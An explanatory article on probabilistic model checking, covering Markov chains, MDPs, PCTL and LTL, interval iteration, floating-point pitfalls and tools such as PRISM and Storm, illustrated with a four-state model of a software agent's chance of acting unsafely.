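# Temporal logic and the probability that an AI-driven system behaves correctly

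## Markov models, temporal logic and the probability of correct behaviour

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, such as that it never enters a certain condition or that it eventually reaches another. Many systems behave partly at random. A robot's wheels slip, and a program built on a language model may respond to the same request in different ways. A mathematical model of such a system's behaviour and a requirement written in temporal logic together determine the probability that the system meets the requirement.

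Probabilistic model checking is the field of computer science that works out such numbers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when researchers found it difficult to establish that randomised algorithms were correct, especially when several processes ran at once. Its uses have since spread to airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and more recently to robots and systems with machine-learned parts. The number always concerns the model. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, describes verification as a proof that the model satisfies the specification, meaning the formal requirement. Such a proof does not establish that the model fits the real system.

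### A system that acts by chance

A software agent that carries out a task for its operator might be modelled with four states. In W the agent is working, in C it is checking its result, in D the task is done, and in U the agent has done something unsafe, such as deleting files without permission. The agent starts in W. Each row of the table gives illustrative probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state.

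| From | to W | to C | to D | to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (working) | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C (checking) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| D (done) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D and U are final: an agent that enters either of them stays there.

An ordinary model checker, a program that compares a model with a temporal-logic formula, ignores these probabilities and uses only the information about which steps are possible. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that it returns "yes" or "no", and that a "no" comes with a run that breaks the requirement. For this agent, the checker returns "no" for the requirement never to enter U, with the single step from W to U as the counterexample. It also returns "no" for the requirement always to finish the task, because of the same step. Both verdicts would stay the same if we divided both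 probabilities of entering U by a million or multiplied them by twenty, adjusting the other entries so that each row still added up to 1. The first of these agents might be fit for use, while the second plainly is not.

So a useful question about the agent must include a quantity. One can ask for the probability of entering U, or ask whether that probability stays below a threshold, say 0.05. The second question again has a yes-or-no answer, but this time the answer depends on the numbers in the table.

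### Markov chains and the measure on runs

The table defines a Markov chain, a model whose next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the present state. It has a set of states S, an initial state, a matrix P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and a labelling function L that attaches to each state the basic statements that are true there. Each row of P sums to 1. In the example, L(W) = {working}, L(C) = {checking}, L(D) = {done} and L(U) = {unsafe}. Requirements refer only to labels, not to individual states, so the same formula about `unsafe` also applies to a model with a million states, thousands of which carry that label.

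The assumption that the next step depends only on the present state is a strong one. In this chain, an agent that has failed five checks in a row has the same 0.80 chance of passing the sixth as it had of passing the first. Where that seems wrong, the modeller can put the history into the state by splitting C into "first check", "second check" and so on, which makes the model larger. A step of a Markov chain has no length in seconds, but Kwiatkowska and Parker note that a model can also track time with state variables that count steps.

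A run is one infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … in which every step has positive probability. Runs are infinite even when the agent stops, because a final state simply repeats. It takes some care to give probabilities to such objects, since in many chains every single infinite run has probability zero. The standard construction, which Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, set out in detail, starts from finite beginnings instead. Take a finite sequence of states and collect all infinite runs that begin with it. This collection is a cylinder, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the finite sequence:

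Pr(all runs that begin s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₀, s₁) · P(s₁, s₂) · … · P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Runs that begin W, C, D therefore have probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and those that begin W, W, C, D have probability 0.28 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.1568. No run begins in both ways, so the agent reaches D within three steps with probability 0.56 + 0.1568 = 0.7168. Runs that take longer to reach D add infinitely many further terms, and a small system of linear equations gives the total probability of reaching D.

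The products fix the probability of every cylinder, and by measure theory these probabilities extend in exactly one way to all the sets that can be built from cylinders using countable unions and complements. Forejt and colleagues note that the runs satisfying a formula of either logic described below always form such a set. A requirement therefore always has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the model meets it.

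In the example, the agent stops with probability 1, even though there are runs on which it never stops. The run W, W, W, … is possible, since the agent may stay in W at every step, but the chance of remaining in W for n steps is 0.28ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. More generally, an agent in W or C moves to a final state with probability at least 0.02 at each step, so the chance that it has not stopped after n steps is at most 0.98ⁿ, which also shrinks to zero. As Kwiatkowska and Parker point out, "with probability 1" is a weaker claim than "on every run". An ordinary model checker would reject the claim that the agent always stops, even though the runs on which it never stops have total probability zero.

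### Chance and choice

A Markov chain represents all uncertainty with known probabilities, but often nobody knows these probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov model in which an action is chosen in each state before the next state is drawn at random. Its transition function gives a probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a available in s. The model assigns no probabilities to the choice of action.

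Kwiatkowska and Parker use probability for behaviour whose distribution the modeller knows, and open choice for an environment whose distribution is unknown. Forejt and colleagues give further reasons for leaving a choice open: several processes may run in parallel in an unpredictable order, part of the system may be too complicated to model in detail, or the choice may belong to a controller still to be designed.

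For an AI agent, the line between chance and choice can be drawn in different places. If a language model's output varies from sample to sample with a stable frequency, that variation is chance. User requests are harder to classify. Treating them as chance gives a probability that is valid for one assumed mix of users, while treating them as choice gives a bound that covers every possible user, including one who finds the worst request each time, and so may be very pessimistic. Uncertain Markov models, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues count among the newer developments, offer a middle way. In these models the probabilities themselves are uncertain, for instance because they come from limited data. In an interval MDP, for example, the 0.02 in the agent's table could become a range from 0.01 to 0.04.

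A policy settles the choices that an MDP leaves open. In general, it maps the history so far to a distribution over the available actions, so it may have memory and may be random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Runs have probabilities only once a policy is fixed, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The chain can keep the MDP's states if the policy is memoryless, but each state must also record the memory's contents if the policy has finite memory.

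Forejt and colleagues use a small MDP to show how much the probability of success can depend on the policy. A system tries to complete a task and, after start-up, can choose between two procedures. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a failure state, where the system can either stop for good or reset. A policy that always takes the safe procedure succeeds with probability 1, since the chance of n restarts in a row is 0.7ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. A policy that takes the risky procedure at once, and stops if it fails, succeeds with probability 0.5. The MDP therefore has a single probability of success only once the policy is fixed. Over all policies, the minimum is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The minimum is the guarantee when an unknown environment makes the choices,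 and the maximum is what the best controller can achieve when the designer makes them.

### The temporal operators

Abate's *Probabilistic temporal logics* defines temporal logic as a formal language for specifying and reasoning about how a system's behaviour changes over time. Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The table applies the added operators to one run of the agent: W, W, C, W, C, D, D, D and so on.

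| Formula | Meaning | On this run |
|---|---|---|
| `X working` | next: the second state is W | true |
| `working U checking` | until: the agent checks at some point, and works at every step before that | true |
| `working U done` | the agent finishes, and works at every step before that | false, because it also checks |
| `F done` | eventually: the agent finishes at some point | true |
| `F≤4 done` | the agent finishes within four steps | false, it takes five |
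| `G ¬unsafe` | always: the agent is never in U | true |

Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. `F a` is short for `true U a`, and `G a` is short for `¬F ¬a`, since something always holds exactly when its opposite never occurs. The probability of `G ¬unsafe` is therefore 1 minus the probability of `F unsafe`. These operators depend only on whether a label is present. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles real-valued signals such as speed or distance, and also measures by how much a run meets a requirement.

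### PCTL and LTL

Two logics combine these operators with probability in different ways. Hansson and Jonsson introduced the first, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), for Markov chains in 1994, and Bianco and de Alfaro took it to MDPs a year later. Its starting point was CTL, an older logic in which one can state that something happens on all runs from a state or on some run. PCTL replaces "all" and "some" with a bound on a probability. It has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false of a run:

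```
φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ψ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

Here a is a label, k a number of steps, p a probability, and ⋈ one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. A state s of a Markov chain satisfies `P≥p [ψ]` if the runs that start in s and satisfy ψ have probability at least p. In the example, C satisfies `P≥0.8 [X done]` and W does not. In an MDP, the bound must hold under every policy. To claim that some policy reaches the bound, one therefore writes `¬P<p [ψ]`, which means that not every policy gives ψ a probability below p. For a Markov chain, tools also accept `P=? [ψ]` and return the probability itself.

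Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only one kind of formula, and each is true or false of a single run:

```
ψ ::= true | a | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ
```

A label is true of a run if the first state carries it. `X ψ` is true of a run if ψ is true of the run without its first state. `ψ₁ U ψ₂` is true of a run if, for some i, ψ₂ is true of the run from position i onwards and ψ₁ is true of the run from every earlier position. Probability is applied only once, to the set of all runs that satisfy the whole formula.

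In practice, PCTL differs from LTL in allowing only one temporal operator inside each P, so any further nesting needs another P with its own bound. Forejt and colleagues warn that the meaning of nested formulas can be subtle. For the agent, the LTL formula `F (checking ∧ X working)` means that at some point it checks its result and goes back to work. A run that begins W, C, D does not satisfy it. The nearest PCTL path formula is `F (checking ∧ P≥0.1 [X working])`. Its inner part holds at every visit to C, because the chance of going back to work from that state is 0.19. The run W, C, D therefore satisfies the PCTL formula even though the agent never went back to work, since the nested P depends on what could have happened from C rather than on what happened in the run.

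Engineers sometimes want a statement that nests one probability inside another. One example from Forejt and colleagues is `¬oper → P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])]`. It means that a system that is out of operation will, with probability 1, reach a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of running for 100 time units without interruption. No LTL formula with a single probability around it has this meaning.

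Here are three requirements on the agent in English, with their translations.

- "With probability at least 0.95, the agent finishes its task without doing anything unsafe first." This becomes `P≥0.95 [¬unsafe U done]`, a reach-avoid property. Because U is final in this model, `F done` would have the same probability. In a model where the agent could recover from U and carry on, the two would come apart.
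- "The chance of an unsafe act in the first ten steps is at most 5%." This becomes `P≤0.05 [F≤10 unsafe]`.
- "When the agent checks its result, it goes on to finish, with 90% reliability." The English is ambiguous. With an LTL formula inside the bound it becomes `P≥0.9 [G (checking → F done)]`: on at least 90% of runs, every check has a finish somewhere after it. In PCTL it becomes `P≥1 [G (checking → P≥0.9 [F done])]`: wherever the agent checks, its chance of finishing from there is at least 0.9.

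A run that goes straight from W to U satisfies the LTL version of the third requirement, `G (checking → F done)`, because the run contains no check. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore higher than the agent's success rate.

### Safety and liveness

Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing" during a run, and a liveness property requires some "good thing". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes these definitions exact by treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set, so every violation happens at an identifiable moment. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in the set.

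`G ¬unsafe` is a safety property, and a run violates it as soon as it visits U. `F done` is a liveness property, but adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because no later step can satisfy `F≤10 done` once ten steps have passed without a finish. Forejt and colleagues likewise list termination within k steps as a safety property.

The classification depends on the requirement, not the model. Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any continuation, including ones that the agent's Markov chain rules out. In the chain, a run that has entered U never reaches D, but the sequence W, U, D, D, … still satisfies `F done`, so reaching U does not by itself violate the requirement. Only someone who knows the model can conclude from a visit to U that the task will never be done.

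Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. The reach-avoid property `¬unsafe U done` can fail at a definite moment, when the agent enters an unsafe state before finishing, or because the agent never finishes. It is the intersection of a safety property (nothing unsafe happens before the finish) and a liveness property (the agent finishes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such an intersection. Their argument starts with the smallest safety property R̄ that contains a given property R. Let L be the set of all sequences except those that are in R̄ but outside R. Then R is the intersection of R̄ and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would lie in R̄ and outside R. Removing them from R̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains R, which contradicts the choice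 of R̄.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. For safety, Alpern and Schneider point to invariance arguments, in which some condition holds at the start and every step preserves it. Liveness needs a well-foundedness argument, which typically uses a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and cannot fall forever. The two classes also differ in what a finite log can show. An engineer with a log of the agent's first thousand steps can see whether it did anything unsafe in that time. But if the agent is still switching between W and C when the log ends, the log alone cannot show that `F done` is false.

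### Questions about the agent, and what can support an answer

Even for this tiny agent, the table of probabilities does not immediately show the exact probability that it ends in D, the probability that it does so within ten steps, or the average number of steps it needs. Its operator may also want to know whether the agent behaves differently when it has access to a secret, which requires comparing runs with one another, or what happens when an attacker chooses its inputs. If the four states are replaced with the position and speed of a vehicle controlled by a neural network, there is no finite table to start from. The 0.02 may come from a few hundred logged runs, in which case the true value could be 0.01 or 0.04. A real agent may also behave differently after its fifth failed check than after its first.

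The support for a satisfaction probability depends on the system and the method used. For a finite model with known probabilities, an algorithm can calculate it from the whole model, and Kwiatkowska and Parker stress that this analysis is exhaustive, unlike simulation. Kwiatkowska describes the established tools as limited to state-based models, so for a continuous system or one containing a neural network, researchers often build a finite abstraction and prove how much its probability can differ from the original's. Others instead look for a supermartingale certificate, a function on states whose expected value does not rise from step to step. Once found and checked, it gives a proven bound on the probability, though seldom the exact value. Statistical model checking estimates the probability from sampled runs, with a stated error and confidence, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues find that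 it works particularly well for Markov chains and requirements with a finite time horizon. Language models often have no agreed set of states or transition probabilities, so researchers run the system on a collection of tasks and count how often it meets the requirement, which gives a frequency for those tasks under those conditions.

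## Exact calculation on finite models

A short hand calculation from the four-state agent's table of probabilities gives the chance that it ever does something unsafe. A probabilistic model checker follows the same steps on models with millions of states. At that size, it usually computes successively closer approximations to the solution of the equations instead of solving them directly, and until 2014 nobody had published a reliable rule for when it could stop.

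### Checking a PCTL formula on a Markov chain

The algorithm works through the subformulas of a PCTL formula from the inside out, finding the set of states in which each one is true. Labels, "and" and "not" need only simple operations on sets. Formulas of the form `P⋈p [ψ]` take more work, because the algorithm must calculate the probability of ψ from every state and compare it with p. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) describes the procedure as the standard one for CTL, apart from the `P` operator.

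For `X φ`, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of moving to a φ-state in one step. A step bound k takes k rounds of the same kind. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching U from s within k steps. Then x₀ is 1 for U and 0 for every other state, and

xₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ(s′), summed over all next states s′

The first round gives 0.02 for W and 0.01 for C, and the second gives 0.0326 and 0.0138. The third gives 0.28 × 0.0326 + 0.70 × 0.0138 + 0.02 ≈ 0.039 for W. After ten rounds the value for W is 0.0459, so the agent meets the requirement `P≤0.05 [F≤10 unsafe]`.

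Without a step bound, the algorithm starts with two graph searches. The first works backwards from U to find every state that can reach it. All other states have probability 0, and here D is the only one. The second finds the states with probability 1, from which no run can reach a probability-0 state without passing through U first. Here only U qualifies, because both W and C can lead to D. The searches use only which steps are possible, so rounding cannot affect them. The first search is also necessary because the equation for D is x_D = x_D, which any number satisfies.

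Two unknowns remain:

```
x_W = 0.28 · x_W + 0.70 · x_C + 0.02
x_C = 0.19 · x_W + 0.01
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.587 · x_W = 0.027. The probability of ever reaching U is therefore 27/587 ≈ 0.046 from W and about 0.019 from C. Since the agent stops with probability 1, it finishes its task with probability 0.954 from W and 0.981 from C. It narrowly meets the requirement `P≥0.95 [¬unsafe U done]`.

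A model checker evaluates the nested requirement `P≥1 [G (checking → P≥0.9 [F done])]` from the inside out. The inner formula `P≥0.9 [F done]` is true in W, C and D and false in U. The implication is true in all four states because U is not labelled `checking`, so the outer probability is 1. If the inner bound were 0.99, C would fail it, and every run that visits C would violate the requirement. The agent visits C with probability 0.70/0.72 ≈ 0.972, so the outer probability would drop from 1 to 0.028. A small numerical error in an inner formula can likewise cause a large error in the outer probability if it puts a state on the wrong side of a bound.

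### The best and the worst policy

For an MDP, the algorithm calculates the largest or the smallest probability over all policies. Since a bound must hold under every policy, the largest probability decides an upper bound such as `P≤0.05`, and the smallest decides a lower bound. With x(s) = 1 in the goal states, the equations for the other states are:

```
largest:    x(s) = max over actions a of  Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)
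smallest:   x(s) = min over actions a of  Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)
```

Where these equations have several solutions, the true probabilities are the smallest one. Policies without memory or randomness are enough to attain both extremes.

In the earlier MDP with a safe and a risky procedure, let x be the value in the state where the system chooses between them, and f the value in the failure state, where it can stop for good or reset. For the largest probability, x = max(0.3 + 0.7x, 0.5 + 0.5f) and f = max(0, x), and the only solution is x = 1. For the smallest, f = 0 because a policy may stop in the failure state, so x = min(0.3 + 0.7x, 0.5) = 0.5. These are the two extremes given earlier.

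Linear programming solves such equations exactly in polynomial time, but it does not seem to scale to large systems (Haddad and Monmege, 2016, *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*). Most tools therefore use value iteration, which starts with 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand sides of the equations. After k rounds, each value is the highest (or lowest) probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The values rise towards the true ones but may never reach them.

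### When to stop

For about a decade, tools stopped value iteration once the values barely changed from one round to the next. But a small change may only mean that the values are converging slowly. For example, suppose a system waits in its current state with probability 0.999998 at each step, and otherwise moves with equal probability to "done" or "unsafe". The probability that it ends in "unsafe" is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.000001, so a tool that stops at changes below 0.00001 will report 0.000001.

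Real tools have made errors of this kind. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues ran model checkers on an MDP with only 41 states, adapted from Haddad and Monmege's work. The correct answer is 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC returned 0. Such errors can also occur without tiny probabilities. Baier and colleagues describe a row of n states in which each step moves one place forward or back to the start, with probability ½ each. After n rounds the values change by only 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, yet the error in the expected cost is still more than 3/8.

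In *Reachability in MDPs*, their first paper on the problem, Haddad and Monmege proposed bounding the true value from both sides. Another group found the same method independently, according to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023). The method, called interval iteration, runs a second sequence alongside the first, using the same equations but starting from 1 wherever the probability is not known to be 0. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. For the agent, the bounds on the probability of reaching U from W change as follows.

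| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0388 | 0.2832 |
| 5 | 0.0440 | 0.1108 |
| 10 | 0.0459 | 0.0487 |

After ten rounds both bounds are below 0.05, so the agent stays under that threshold, although the second significant figure is still uncertain. Ten more rounds shrink the gap between the bounds to about five millionths. Here, the gap after a given number of rounds is the probability that the agent has not stopped within that many steps.

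In an MDP, the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. Suppose a policy can move back and forth between states A and B indefinitely, or leave A for a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The maximum probability of reaching the goal is 0.5, but if A and B both start at 1, they stay at 1 because moving to the other state always looks like the best action. A and B form an end component, a set of states in which a policy can stay forever while still being able to move between all of them. Haddad and Monmege remove end components before the iteration begins. For the largest probability, they merge each one into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. For the smallest, a policy can avoid the goal by staying inside, so every end component other than the goal gets the value 0. The equations then have a single solution, and both sequences converge to it.

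Haddad and Monmege also prove a bound on how fast this happens. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final part of the model. After n · I steps, the probability of not having reached a final part is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. For the agent, η = 0.01 and I = 1, so the bound after ten steps is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, while the actual probability is about 0.003. The theorem guarantees convergence, but the bound is a poor guide to how long a particular calculation will take.

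Haddad and Monmege reported no experiments. Baier and colleagues ran some, and found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks as well as on artificial examples. They also extended the method to expected costs, where 1 no longer works as an upper starting value, so the algorithm must first derive an upper value from the model. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a later variant that doesn't need these starting values and performed reasonably against interval iteration on a large benchmark set. Hartmanns notes that all these methods need about twice the memory of plain value iteration, and thinks this may be unavoidable if the error is to have a guaranteed bound.

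### State explosion

Memory matters because the number of states grows quickly as agents are added. Ten copies of the four-state agent that compete for a shared resource have 4¹⁰ joint states, a little over a million, and twenty copies have more than a trillion. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on exact calculation.

The model can record just how many agents are in each state, but only if the agents are identical and the requirement does not single one out. Ten agents then need 286 joint states and twenty need 1,771. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model checker Storm uses symmetries of this kind when it builds models of how component failures cause a system to fail.

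Symbolic storage represents all the states without listing them one by one. A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a function of yes-or-no variables and stores identical parts only once. With probabilities at its end points, such a diagram can hold a whole transition matrix. Symbolic storage works well when the model has a regular structure, as models written in a few lines of code often do. Andriushchenko and colleagues report mixed results from an extension of PRISM for models with an opponent. On a model with 14.6 million states, the symbolic version finished in 63 seconds, while the version that lists states ran out of memory at 8 GB. On a model with 30,002 states, the symbolic version took 263 seconds, while the version that lists states took 161.

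A third option is to explore only the part of the model that matters for the answer, as the tool PET does. On one model with 119,305 states, PET and Storm both took about 42 seconds, with PET marginally faster. On another model of similar size, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took five seconds.

### PRISM, Storm and the QComp comparison

PRISM and Storm are the two best-known general tools. PRISM's modelling language has become a common format. A model in this language consists of modules with variables and commands. Each command specifies when a step is possible and how it can change the variables, with what probabilities. The tool works out the states and the matrix from this description. The table compares what the two tools offered in QComp 2023, a comparison of verification tools reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

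| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | graphical interface, Java | C++ and Python |
| Logics | PCTL, LTL and a combination of both | the same |
| Several objectives at once | trade-off curves for two | trade-off curves for two or more |
| Policies that see only part of the state | upper and lower bounds | upper and lower bounds |
| Probabilities given as parameters | yes | yes |
| Probabilities given as intervals | yes | not entered in this category |
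| Opponents | through the extension PRISM-games | through the extension Tempest |

QComp 2023 covered 19 tools in ten categories. Earlier editions timed the tools on basic questions about Markov chains and MDPs, while the 2023 edition turned to harder problems, many of which had tool support that was still at an early stage. The organisers avoid naming a winner. The tools' developers co-wrote the report, but they have published the models and logs for the categories in which they measured performance.

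A tool that keeps a list of a model's states must first build it, which can be difficult. No tool could handle 25 of 229 benchmark models, because they took longer than 30 minutes or used unsupported features. Storm's ordinary engine built 202 of the other 204. Once the states are in memory, the calculation can be quick. Storm took 1.3 seconds to find a long-run average for a wireless network model with 284,446 states.

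PRISM, Storm and a third tool, EPMC, all used the same method, based on value iteration, to answer 46 questions about whether a single policy can reach several targets at once. Their answers were inconsistent on 12 of the 46. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept these cases in the speed comparison because working out the correct answer was not trivial. Since mature tools can disagree even when they share a method, any important result is worth checking with a second tool.

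### Several models that depend on one another

Some numbers in a model may come from another model. For instance, the agent's 0.80 chance of passing a check could come from a separate model of the checking program. If that program's accuracy depended on how often the agent called it, neither model could be solved before the other.

Calinescu, Gerasimou and Getir Yaman (2026), in *Verification of Multi-Model Stochastic Systems*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, present a framework named ULTIMATE for such cases. An earlier version of the work, Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, sets out the algorithm with the example of a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. It uses four models:

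- a continuous-time Markov chain, in which steps happen at random moments, for picking up the coat within 90 seconds;
- a Markov chain for a monitor that judges whether the user is content, using a fast classifier, a slower and more accurate one, or both;
- a Markov chain for the controller that decides how often the monitor uses each classifier;
- a partially observable MDP, in which the policy sees only part of the state, for the dressing itself. The robot can dress the user slowly or fast, and knows the user's condition only through the monitor.

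The user of ULTIMATE specifies which numbers in one model are answers to temporal-logic questions about another. The tool represents these links as a graph and groups models that depend on each other in a circle. It then works through the groups in order, so that each number is computed before a later group uses it. Numbers from outside the models, such as the rate at which the robot picks up coats, come from logged data, either as simple averages or through Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior estimate.

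The monitor and its controller depend on each other, since the controller depends on the monitor's accuracy and the monitor depends on the controller's choice of classifiers. For Markov chains like these, ULTIMATE keeps the unknown numbers as symbols, so model checking returns formulas instead of values. ULTIMATE then solves the resulting equations numerically. Where formulas are not available, it searches for input values that the model checkers return as closely as possible.

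Calinescu and colleagues tried the framework on five systems. The times are averages over ten runs on a laptop.

| System | Models | Question | Circular? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | the four above | smallest probability that dressing fails | yes | 3.10 |
| Motion sensor and smart lighting | two Markov chains | probability of detecting a large object that is present | yes | 2.30 |
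| Robot fleet with human supervisor | an MDP per robot, one Markov chain | expected number of failed robots | no | 0.03 |
| Currency trading and disk power management | a discrete-time and a continuous-time chain | expected completion time | yes | 1.50 |
| Two robots crossing a grid | a game and a Markov chain | sum of both robots' chances of arriving without a crash | no | 2.60 |

These cases show that the method works across very different kinds of model, and Calinescu and colleagues report that no earlier tool could handle any of the five combinations. The cases are small (the fleet has two robots and the grid is 7 × 7), so the run times are weak evidence about larger systems. The framework has a proof that it returns the correct value, but for circular groups the proof assumes that the solver finds "the relevant solution" of the equations and does not show that the equations have only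 one solution. Another reason the dressing robot's answer is approximate is that no algorithm can always decide whether a probability in a partially observable MDP exceeds a threshold, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, so the tools approximate the probability.

Passing a single number between models also loses information. If poor light makes the robot more likely both to drop the coat and to misjudge the user, the two failures tend to occur together. Two separate probabilities cannot represent this unless the modeller includes lighting conditions in both models.

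### What "exact" covers

Even interval iteration can give a wrong answer, because computers round numbers. The usual 64-bit format cannot exactly represent 1/10 or most of the values that arise during the iteration. Hartmanns tested this with a small Markov chain that reaches its goal with probability ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. The claim that this probability is at most ½ is false, but 64-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to ½. PRISM and Storm both reported the claim as true in their default settings, and Storm did so even with its option for guaranteed error bounds. Both tools gave the right answer with exact fractions, which are practical only for relatively small models.

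Hartmanns proposes always rounding the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, which keeps the true value between them. If the threshold in the formula also lies between them, the correct answer is "unknown". In 2021, neither PRISM nor Storm appeared to check for this case.

An error of 10⁻¹⁸ will rarely matter to an operator who wants to know whether a risk is below 5%. The agent's risk of about 0.046 is below that limit by a far larger margin, and hand calculation gives it exactly as 27/587. But that fraction is exact only for the table as written. If the chance of an unsafe act while working is 0.01 instead of 0.02, adjusting the chance of staying in W to compensate, the probability of ever reaching U is 17/577, or about 0.029. If the chance is 0.04, the probability is 47/607, or about 0.077, which is above the 5% limit. Each fraction is exact for its own table, but the calculation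 cannot be used to determine which table describes the agent.

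## Liveness, deadlines, costs and trade-offs

Suppose the agent in W can either work, with the probabilities in the table, or wait, which keeps it in W with probability 1. The agent is now a small MDP. A policy that always works satisfies `G ¬unsafe` with probability 0.954. A policy that always waits satisfies it with probability 1, so it is optimal if safety is the only requirement, even though the agent never does any work.

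The reach-avoid property `¬unsafe U done` closes this loophole because it also requires the agent to finish. Always waiting scores 0 and always working scores 0.954. Researchers who test language-model agents use a similar measure, the safe success rate, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. This rate can be low even when a filter stops most unsafe actions, as *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found in an experiment with two language models. Dantas and colleagues give that finding their lowest certainty rating because no independent study has replicated its figures.

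Reach-avoid covers a single task that finishes. Requirements that concern a whole infinite run, such as every request getting an answer, need a more general method.

### From a formula to an automaton

The PCTL algorithm cannot handle the nested operators of an LTL formula such as `G (checking → F done)`, the earlier requirement that every check is eventually followed by a finish. The standard method first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one state at a time.

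Two automaton states are enough here. The automaton is in "clear" when every check has been followed by a finish, and in "pending" when the agent has checked and not finished since. It starts in "clear", moves to "pending" when it reads `checking`, returns to "clear" when it reads `done`, and otherwise stays where it is. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often. An automaton that accepts runs by this kind of rule is called a Büchi automaton.

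The next step is to run the automaton and the model side by side, which gives a larger model called the product. Each of its states pairs a state of the agent with a state of the automaton. The transition probabilities are still the agent's, because the automaton adds no randomness. Without the wait action, the product has six reachable states. W appears twice, as W/clear before the first check and as W/pending after a failed one.

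With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and visits every state in that set infinitely often. The probability that a run satisfies the acceptance rule is therefore the total probability of reaching the sets that satisfy it.

| Final set | In "clear" infinitely often? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| D/clear | yes | 0.954 |
| U/clear | yes | 0.028 |
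| U/pending | no | 0.018 |

The formula's satisfaction probability is 0.954 + 0.028 = 0.982. The 0.028 comes from the runs that go to U before any check.

The method works for every LTL formula, and more generally for every omega-regular property, meaning any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. Some of these requirements cannot be expressed in LTL, for example that the agent checks at every second step, whatever it does in between.

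### Policies, end components and memory

Restoring the wait action makes the product an MDP, so the final sets depend on the policy. End components, in which a policy can stay forever, replace them. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) states that inside an end component, some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The algorithm therefore looks for end components that satisfy the acceptance rule. As *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) explains, the largest probability of satisfying the formula is then the largest probability of reaching one of these components.

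W/clear with the wait action is an accepting end component, so the largest probability of satisfying the formula is 1, achieved when the agent waits from the start and never checks anything. W/pending with the wait action is an end component but not an accepting one. Under the policy with the smallest probability, the agent works until the first check and then waits forever in W/pending if the check sends it back to W. The agent reaches C with probability 0.972, and from there it returns to W with probability 0.19 or goes to U with probability 0.01. This policy therefore violates the formula with probability 0.972 × 0.20 = 0.194 and satisfies it with probability 0.806, so the agent with a wait action fails `P≥0.9 [G (checking → F done)]`.

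This policy needs memory, because it works in W before the first check and waits in W afterwards. A memoryless policy on the agent's own four states cannot get below 0.982. A memoryless policy is enough in the product, because the automaton's state records the relevant history.

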